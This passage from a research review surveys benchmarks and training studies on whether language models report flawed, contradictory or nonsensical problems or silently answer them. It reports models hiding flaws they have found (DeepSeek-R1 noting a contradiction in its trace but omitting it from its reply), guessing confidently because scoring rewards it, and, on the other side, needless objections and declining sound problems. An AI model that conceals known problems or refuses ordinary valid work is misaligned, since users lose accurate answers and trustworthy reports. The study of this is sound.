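A model that silently fills a gap in a programming task can produce code that runs but does the wrong thing. In *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built 1,800 flawed programming tasks from two standard collections. They deleted necessary information from some, such as a variable name or a constant, and inserted misleading comments or hints into others. They gave the tasks to 15 models, with and without PCBench's instruction to check the premises for errors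 before answering.

| Model | Flaws reported without instruction (%) | With instruction (%) | Length on flawed tasks, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57 | 77 | 2,493 → 2,734 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 31 | 79 | 274 → 601 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 81 | 314 → 554 |
| Llama 3 70B | 16 | 46 | 347 → 301 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 71 | 599 → 852 |
| Average of 15 models | 28 | 65 | 548 → 703 |

The pattern matches the one in mathematics, and o4-mini again has the lowest rate without the instruction. Li and colleagues conclude that the models can find the errors but rarely look for them unless told to.

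The instruction made replies about 28% longer on average and more than doubled the length of GPT-4.1-mini's. Some of the extra text is useful, since a reply that reports a flaw has to describe it. But the instruction shortened DeepSeek-R1's replies to easy flawed problems in PCBench.

The researchers gave the instruction only with flawed tasks, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. This matters in programming because specifications often leave details to the programmer. The benchmark counts a missing variable name as a defect, but many users would prefer the model to choose a name itself. A model that stopped to question every such detail would score well on the benchmark but be frustrating to work with.

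### Answering under each reading

The prompts discussed so far push the model towards rejecting a flawed problem. Another approach is to have the model answer the problem once for each consistent reading of the data. The model still repairs the problem, but it discloses the repairs and does not have to guess which correction the user would want.

In *FLOWEDIT*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such a prompt on problems with conflicting or ambiguous data. One is about a rectangular warehouse foundation, 20 metres long and 0.6 metres deep, made of concrete that costs $300 per cubic metre. The architect's plans make the width 60% of the length, or 12 metres, but the building code requires at least 15 metres. The concrete costs $43,200 if the plans are right and $54,000 if the code applies.

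Their prompt tells the model that the problem is ill-posed and asks it to analyse the conflicts, then list interpretations. For each interpretation, the model must state which conditions it accepts, which it discards, and what answer follows. As a safeguard, the prompt tells the model to give exactly one interpretation if there is no real contradiction. The comparison prompt asks for reasoning and a final answer without mentioning conflicts.

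The dataset includes sound problems whose data only appear to conflict. A reply succeeded only if its set of answers matched the reference set exactly. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged with equal weight for each of the three subject areas. Each arrow goes from the rate under the comparison prompt to the rate under the prompt that discloses the flaw.

| Model | Sound problems | Two valid readings | Three valid readings |
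|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24 → 18 | 30 → 29 | 39 → 58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 → 21 | 26 → 33 | 45 → 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 → 9 | 29 → 30 | 26 → 42 |

The prompt helped most with three readings, though some of those averages include very small groups of problems. With the prompt, GPT-5 and Gemini did slightly worse on sound problems, possibly because they invented conflicts, while Haiku did better.

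These scores are hard to trust as a measure of ability. One sound problem is to count the ways to draw three marbles from a jar so that at least one is blue, which should be easy for GPT-5. Yet GPT-5 solved only 24% of the sound problems even with the comparison prompt. A 4-billion-parameter model that Tang and colleagues trained on the dataset beat GPT-5 on sound problems in two of the three subject areas. The trained model may have learned which answers are marked correct in the dataset, including what is labelled a real conflict. The comparison prompt also calls for a single answer, so success on problems with several readings depends on whether the model lists more than one anyway.

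The format also leaves the user to choose between answers. Someone who receives two prices for the foundation has to know whether the building code applies, and the model's layout can make an optional plan and a legal minimum look like equal alternatives. The number of possible answers also grows quickly. In another problem, a backpack has two price tags and two reported discounts, which gives four possible totals, and a third such conflict would give eight. A program that expects one number could not use these replies without a rule for choosing.

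The format does not suit some flaws. The example about the electron gives no distance, speed or timing data, so no choice among the stated conditions produces an answer. In other cases, the user may not need to choose. In the F1 question, the score is 0.874 whether the model discards the accuracy figure or the claim that the data are balanced. Listing both readings would show the user that the conflict does not affect the result, which neither a plain rejection nor an answer that doesn't mention the conflict would do.

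### The formats side by side

The table gives the main results as percentages before and after each prompt. An empty cell means the study did not measure that side effect. For PremiseSQL, "sound problems" means sound requests that received a query. Its false-alarm rate has no "before" figure because the ordinary prompt did not ask for a verdict.

| Prompt | Model | Flawed problems | Sound problems | False alarms | Added length | Sound controls |
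|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to decline, drug letters | GPT-4 | 0 → 64 | | | | No |
| Permission and reminder, drug letters | GPT-4 | 0 → 94 | | | | No |
| One-step dual critique, questions with false premises | ChatGPT | 59 → 93 | | | | No |
| Critique before calculation, word problems | GPT-4 | 75 → 95 | | 5 → 11 | | Yes |
| Critique before calculation, word problems | GPT-3.5 | 33 → 88 | | 2 → 47 | | Yes |
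| Solving "with criticism", mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 44 → 67 | 88 → 87 | | | Yes |
| Check instruction, programming | Average of 15 | 28 → 65 | | | 28% | No |
| Assessment before a query, PremiseSQL | Average of 16 | 32 → 67 | 99 → 90 | 17 | | Yes |
| Answer under each reading, two readings | GPT-5 | 30 → 29 | 24 → 18 | | | Yes |

The rows cannot be used to rank the prompts, because the flaws, models and grading rules all differ. In the two rows for the same critique-first prompt, GPT-3.5 gained far more hits than GPT-4 but also raised far more false alarms, so a result from one model is a poor guide to how the same wording will affect another.

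### Trying a prompt on both versions

Anyone who plans to use one of these prompts regularly can run a small version of the missing control. They can collect perhaps 30 problems with known answers from the intended work, and make a flawed copy of each by changing one figure or removing one condition. They can then give the model both versions with the ordinary prompt and with the new one, using a separate conversation each time so that the model can't compare the versions.

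It helps to record whether the model named the planted flaw, not only whether it objected. On the sound versions, needless objections and wrong answers both count against the prompt. Thirty pairs are enough to expose a prompt that behaves as the critique-first one did on GPT-3.5, but not to prove that a prompt is safe. The true rate of false alarms could be nearly 10% even if none appear in 30 sound problems. It also helps to repeat the test on another day, because results can change even when the prompt doesn't, as Opus 5's did in the mechanics tests.

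The same method works on a single doubtful problem. If a model objects to the F1 question, the user can change the accuracy from 95% to 88%, which makes the figures consistent, and ask again. If the objection disappears, it was probably about the accuracy. If the model objects just as firmly to the corrected version, its first objection is weak evidence that it had found the flaw.

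## Is the gap built into text generation or produced by training?

A prompt narrows the gap only when someone uses it, so closing the gap in ordinary answers requires changing the models. The change needed depends on the cause. Ahn and colleagues attribute the gap to the way language models produce text, one word at a time. Others attribute it to training and testing, which reward answers but not objections. Training the same models differently should close the gap if training is the cause, but should not be enough if the cause is word-by-word generation.

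### Choosing the task while writing the answer

Ahn and colleagues argue that a model writing word by word chooses between checking a problem and solving it as part of choosing the next word. Once a reply to the F1 question opens with the formula, the most plausible continuation is the rest of the calculation. Asking directly whether a problem is flawed sets the task before the model starts writing, so it can use its ability to find flaws.

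Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reject a similar explanation for a related failure, in which a model states a plausible falsehood instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Their reason is mathematical. Any set of probabilities for whole replies breaks down into probabilities for one word after another:

P(reply) = P(first word) × P(second word, given the first) × P(third word, given the first two) × …

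Any behaviour, including objecting to every flawed problem and never to a sound one, can come from some set of next-word probabilities. Kalai and colleagues note that people also speak one word at a time.

This argument admittedly ignores computation, which leaves room for a weaker version of the claim. The ideal reply to the F1 question might open with an objection, but a model can know to object only if it has already worked out that the accuracy should be about 88%. A model that starts its reply at once has to do that calculation in its hidden states. Reasoning models can write out the check first, so this should limit them much less. Yet DeepSeek-R1 noted the contradiction about Mariah's yarn in its trace and still left it out of its reply. It had already found the contradiction, so a lack of computation cannot explain the omission.

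### Tests that give no credit for objecting

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how models are scored. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance, even when the guess has only a 10% chance of being right. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use this kind of scoring.

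They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above some level t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from guessing is positive only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than t, the confidence threshold. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right loses eight points on average.

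The argument is about uncertainty, but it applies even more strongly to flawed problems. A benchmark normally has a reference answer for every problem, including any that are flawed by accident, so a model gets no credit for objecting, even when it is right. GPT-5.6-Sol lost a point for replying that the electron's travel time could not be determined. Penalising wrong answers would not have helped, because the answer key listed 33 nanoseconds as correct. To reward objections, a test has to include problems that its designers know are flawed and count an objection as the right answer.

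This shows which behaviour the scoring favours. How much of a model's actual behaviour comes from such scoring is a question for experiments.

### Changing the reward

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, ran such an experiment on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition maths problems using reinforcement fine-tuning, which developers widely use to improve reasoning. In this method, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

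During training, a correct answer earned one point and anything else earned zero. The prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the model did not know the answer, but that reply never earned a point because the training treated every problem as answerable. After training, the models hardly used it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" to 8% of the unanswerable problems from UMWP, the word-problem set that Liu and colleagues also used, down from 30% before training.

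The researchers then repeated the training but replaced a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones from SUM, which they had built by using o3-mini to alter answerable problems. For the unanswerable problems, only "I don't know" earned the point. Each arrow in the table goes from the result after standard training to the result after training that included unanswerable problems, and all figures are percentages. GSM8K contains answerable school word problems, and AMC 2023 contains 40 answerable competition problems.

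| Model | UMWP: "I don't know" | GSM8K: solved | AMC 2023: solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 → 79 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

Qwen2.5-7B declined 1% of the unanswerable problems after one kind of training and 81% after another. The two kinds of training differed only in the problems used and what earned a reward. In both cases, the model wrote one word at a time and had the same permission to decline, so a fixed limit in the way models generate text cannot explain the difference.

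The models also declined selectively. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 85% of the GSM8K problems, so it declined at most 15% of them, compared with 85% of the unanswerable ones. If the two sets are otherwise similar, these rates give a d′ of at least 2.1. The four models' scores fell by 3 to 10 points on AMC 2023, but by only 1 or 2 on a much larger set of olympiad problems. Some of these losses may come from faulty training data. In a manual check, about 13% of o3-mini's altered problems did not meet the standard, and any that still had an answer would have taught the models to decline sound problems.

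Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable hardly changed the smallest model's behaviour. It declined about 90% of unanswerable problems only when they made up 30% of the training data. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, however, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on sound problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

Reinforcement fine-tuning widened the gap in these models but did not create it, because they declined few unanswerable problems even before it. Shi and colleagues also counted only the exact phrase "I don't know", so their figures cannot show whether the models stopped recognising flaws or only stopped reporting them. The models recovered quickly, which suggests they had only stopped reporting flaws. With enough unanswerable problems in the training mixture, the two models already trained to follow instructions often reached high rates of declining such problems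 within 50 training steps. Hu and colleagues' models likewise needed only 256 examples to start rejecting false premises.

Rewards can also train a model to ask for missing information, which is more useful than declining to answer. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking*, prompted models to ask for anything they needed to solve a problem. In one problem, every second glass in a shop costs 60% of the price, but the price isn't given. Another model played the user and supplied the missing figure. A correct final answer earned one point. Asking about an incomplete problem earned an extra half point, and asking needlessly about a complete one lost the model half a point. After this training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 73.98% of the incomplete problems, up from 0.15%.

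In both experiments, the prompt told the models what to do if they could not answer, so the results show only that training can make models object when the prompt invites them to. Ahn and colleagues tested whether training can also make models object without an invitation.

### How DeIllusionLLM works

Ahn and colleagues' trained model, DeIllusionLLM, starts every reply with a *control token*, a symbol that stands for one of two tasks. One task is diagnosis, in which the model judges whether the question is valid and then gives a reason. The other is to answer the question as usual. The model generates the control token in the same way as any other token, then continues with the reply.

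The researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B each training question from FaultyScience twice, once with the solve prompt and once with the direct question. They put the answer token in front of the first reply and the diagnosis token in front of the second, then trained Qwen to produce both replies to the question. This is *self-distillation*, because the model learns from its own output. It received no outside information about the flaws. For a second variant, they used replies from an OpenAI GPT model instead.

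Training works by reducing the *loss*, a number that is large when the model gives a low probability to the token it should have written. Ordinary training averages the loss over all the tokens in a reply, so in a reply of 200 tokens the control token would count for only 0.5% of the total. Ahn and colleagues gave it a separate term:

loss for one reply = loss on the control token + average loss on all the other tokens

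The choice of task then carries as much weight as all the text that follows. They also gave diagnoses more weight than answers:

loss for one question = loss for the diagnosis + 0.6 × loss for the answer

The table shows results in percent. The FaultyScience column uses the plain solve prompt. The other two columns are controls: 187 questions about causation from the BBH collection and 448 hard science questions from GPQA.

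| Model | FaultyScience | BBH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8 | 42.8 | 34.2 |
| DeIllusionLLM, trained on Qwen's replies | 67.8 | 41.7 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 69.5 | 34.2 |
| DeIllusionLLM, trained on GPT's replies | 42.7 | 69.0 | 38.8 |

The self-distilled model gained 57 points on FaultyScience and got only two fewer questions right on BBH and one fewer on GPQA. However, these controls could hardly have revealed much harm. The BBH questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would score about 50%, more than Qwen scored before the training. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%.

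Some of the remaining errors were silent repairs. One question concerns a robot arm that lifts gears weighing −2 kg and −5 kg, and the model answered as if the weights were positive. In another, an atom has its first two electron levels filled, which makes 10 electrons, but the options are 2, 4 and 6. The model chose 6. (Ahn and colleagues give the correct number as 8, which is also wrong.)

The success of this training weakens the claim that the gap is built into text generation. DeIllusionLLM still writes one token at a time, including the control token, so the training changed what it learned to write without changing how it generates text. The result fits the narrower claim that ordinary training rarely teaches models to decide whether a problem needs checking before they answer it.

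Even for that claim, the experiments did not isolate the effect of the control token. Performance fell with the ordinary loss, which gives the token no extra weight, so the extra weight seems to have helped, but that version still included the token. Training Qwen on the same diagnoses without any token would have shown how much the examples help on their own.

### The diagnosis token on sound questions

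Each training question had been judged flawed by at least one annotator and appeared once with each token, so the model could not learn directly from the examples which questions need a diagnosis. A model that learned only the balance between the tokens would choose diagnosis with probability 1/(1 + 0.6), or 62.5%, for every question, flawed or sound.

The observed rates were 54.1% on FaultyScience, 32.1% on BBH and 19.9% on GPQA. They probably come from the variant trained on GPT's replies, because Ahn and colleagues compare the 54.1% with that variant's success rate of 42.7%. The BBH and GPQA figures are therefore probably not false-alarm rates for the model that scored 67.8%.

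The table shows percentages of all replies. These are not false-alarm rates for either model's replies, because the model often chose one task and carried out the other.

| Test | Diagnosis token, then diagnosis | Diagnosis token, then answer | Answer token, then diagnosis | Answer token, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaultyScience | 51.7 | 2.4 | 25.1 | 20.8 |
| BBH | 5.4 | 26.7 | 7.5 | 60.4 |
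| GPQA | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.0 | 80.1 |

On GPQA, the model answered every question, whichever token it had chosen. On BBH, about 13% of its replies were diagnoses, and more than half of those came after the answer token. The false alarm rate on BBH was therefore at most about 13%, since the model can diagnose a question and conclude that it is valid.

On FaultyScience, more than half of the replies that started with the answer token were still diagnoses, so the model could switch from answering to diagnosing after its first token. This does not fit well with the theory behind the method, which holds that the token determines the task before the writing begins.

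The table also leaves some doubt about which variant it describes. It shows diagnoses for about 77% of the FaultyScience questions, far more than the 42.7% success rate of the variant trained on GPT's replies. Either many of those diagnoses failed, for example by calling a flawed question valid, or the figures come from the self-distilled model instead.

The variant used, whichever it was, diagnosed FaultyScience questions much more often than the control questions. It may have recognised the flaws or responded to the format, because about 90% of FaultyScience questions are open-ended and the control questions are multiple-choice. Testing it on sound coursework questions in the same style as FaultyScience would have separated these explanations.

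### Nonsense questions and newer models

BullshitBench, a test created by Peter Gostev, can be used to compare many newer models. Its 100 questions use real technical terms but make no sense. Forty are about software, and 15 each are about finance, law, medicine and physics. Some mention a plausible framework that does not exist, and others apply a mechanism where it has no meaning. An invented example of the second kind is a request to adjust a company's loan rates for the viscosity of its balance sheet.

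Three AI models grade each reply as "clear pushback" if it rejects the premise, "partial challenge" if it points out a problem but works with the premise anyway, or "accepted nonsense" if it treats the question as valid.

Arena, a platform that ranks AI models, published results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% for models such as GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's models took the top 11 places. The best results from other developers included 78% for Qwen 3.5, 67% for a version of Grok 4.20, and 48% for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Larger models tended to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored 13%.

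Models at both ends of this range generate text word by word, so that cannot explain the differences. Scores also changed quickly between models from the same developer. Anthropic's rose from 43% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% with Sonnet 4.6, while Google's fell from 48% with Gemini 3 Pro to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Arena infers from the scores that developers can train models to detect nonsense. This is the most natural reading, but Arena does not identify what Anthropic did differently.

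The strict top grade accounts for some of the spread. In a May 2026 entry in petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, Gostev's own page for the project, the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly pushed back on 34 of 100 questions, partially challenged 39 and accepted the nonsense in 27. It therefore raised a problem in 73 replies but earned the top grade in only 34. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the method based on 8,000 replies, similarly objects that the score mixes the ability to detect nonsense with a style of refusing to engage with it. All the questions are nonsense, so the test also cannot show how often the high-scoring models reject unusual but sensible questions.

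### More computation, better answers, no more objections

Arena found that longer reasoning did not reliably help models detect flaws on BullshitBench, and that it made detection worse for most model families outside Anthropic's. This suggests that models don't miss flaws only because they reason too little. Arena suggests that training for reasoning rewards solving whatever problem the model receives, so the model uses the extra reasoning to construct an answer. Arena's chart of this effect includes only the models that got worse, so it cannot show the average effect.

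*SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can solve 340 very hard maths problems and whether they object to 99 ill-posed ones. Reviewers had rejected the ill-posed submissions because they were contradictory, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. Most of these flaws were therefore probably accidental, unlike the planted flaws in most other tests. On the ill-posed problems, a reply succeeds only if it identifies the problem as ill-posed, and a refusal that does not address the mathematics fails.

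They ran one model, GPT-OSS-120B, with increasing amounts of computation. The table shows the percentage of problems on which it succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Setting | Sound problems solved | Ill-posed problems diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning | 18.5 | 60.6 |
| High reasoning | 26.5 | 52.5 |
| High reasoning, longer limit | 29.7 | 55.6 |

With the most computation, the model solved 38 more of the sound problems but diagnosed five fewer of the 99 ill-posed ones. A difference of five could easily be chance, so it is not evidence that reasoning harms detection. The result does show that a model can get much better at solving problems without getting better at reporting flawed ones. Qwen3-235B improved at both with a longer limit, but still diagnosed only nine of the 99 ill-posed problems.

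GLM-5, the best model on the ill-posed problems, succeeded in 49.5% of its attempts, but it succeeded at least once in three attempts on 73.7% of the problems. It therefore diagnosed many flaws in one attempt and missed them in another. The model was able to find these flaws, but the misses suggest that it does not check problems reliably.

Models also often miss flaws in recommendation requests. Chen and colleagues found that 11 models had an average detection rate of 51.5% across the 4,623 requests in RPCBench, and none exceeded 60.0%. Size made little difference among the Qwen3.5 models, with a detection rate of 56.5% at 35 billion parameters and 59.0% at 397 billion. Critiques were best at intermediate lengths of reasoning, but this is only a correlation, and a confusing request may cause both long reasoning and a poor critique.

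These results fit the incentive explanation, because more computation mainly improved what training usually rewards, but they don't prove it. Some flaws in research-level mathematics may be too hard for the models to find, and Son and colleagues leave the cause open.

### Obvious nonsense and hidden contradictions

A model's good score on nonsense questions does not predict a good score on other flaws. The table gives percentages for models given more than one test. The mechanics column comes from Yang and Wang's 30 impossible problems, and the PremiseSQL column comes from flawed database requests presented without a warning.

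| Model | BullshitBench | SOOHAK, ill-posed | RPCBench | PremiseSQL | Mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 | | 58 | | |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78 | | 59 | 32 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74–79 | 28 | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 | 41 | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 | | 60 | 27 | 73 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13 | | | 42 | |

The grading rules differ between columns, so a model's scores across a row are not directly comparable. The models' order within each column is more informative. Sonnet 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 54 points on nonsense but scored slightly lower on flawed recommendation requests. Sonnet 4.5 scored far above Gemini 3 Pro on nonsense but well below it on ill-posed mathematics. DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest score in the table on nonsense and the highest on database requests.

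Anthropic's models, which did well on nonsense questions, did not at first do well on mechanics either. Opus 4.8 is newer than any of the models at the top of Arena's ranking, but it rejected only seven of the 30 impossible mechanics problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 22.

The likely reason is that the two kinds of flaw take different work to detect. The wording of a nonsense question reveals the problem, because a balance sheet cannot have viscosity. In the F1 question, the terms are correct, each figure is plausible by itself, and the conflict appears only after a calculation that the requested answer does not need. Probes of hidden states fit this explanation, since the signal before the reply was strong for division by zero and often much weaker for a matrix whose determinant had to be calculated.

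Training a model to object to strange questions can therefore work by changing how it responds to oddities it already detects in the wording, without teaching it to do extra calculations when the wording looks normal. This could also limit DeIllusionLLM, which has to choose its control token before it writes any working and, even in a diagnosis, gives its verdict before its reason. To find a flaw like the one in the F1 question, a model has to do the calculation before it gives a verdict. A reasoning trace allows this, but the model also has to learn to use some of the trace for checking.

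Some evidence suggests that training on one kind of flaw carries over to another. After training with flawed maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B replied "I don't know" to 94% of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, compared with 1% after standard training. But Shi and colleagues did not include SelfAware's answerable questions, so the model may have become too ready to decline factual questions in general. Many of the unanswerable questions are also easy to recognise by their subject. A harder test would be to train a model only on obvious nonsense, then give it paired problems like the F1 question.
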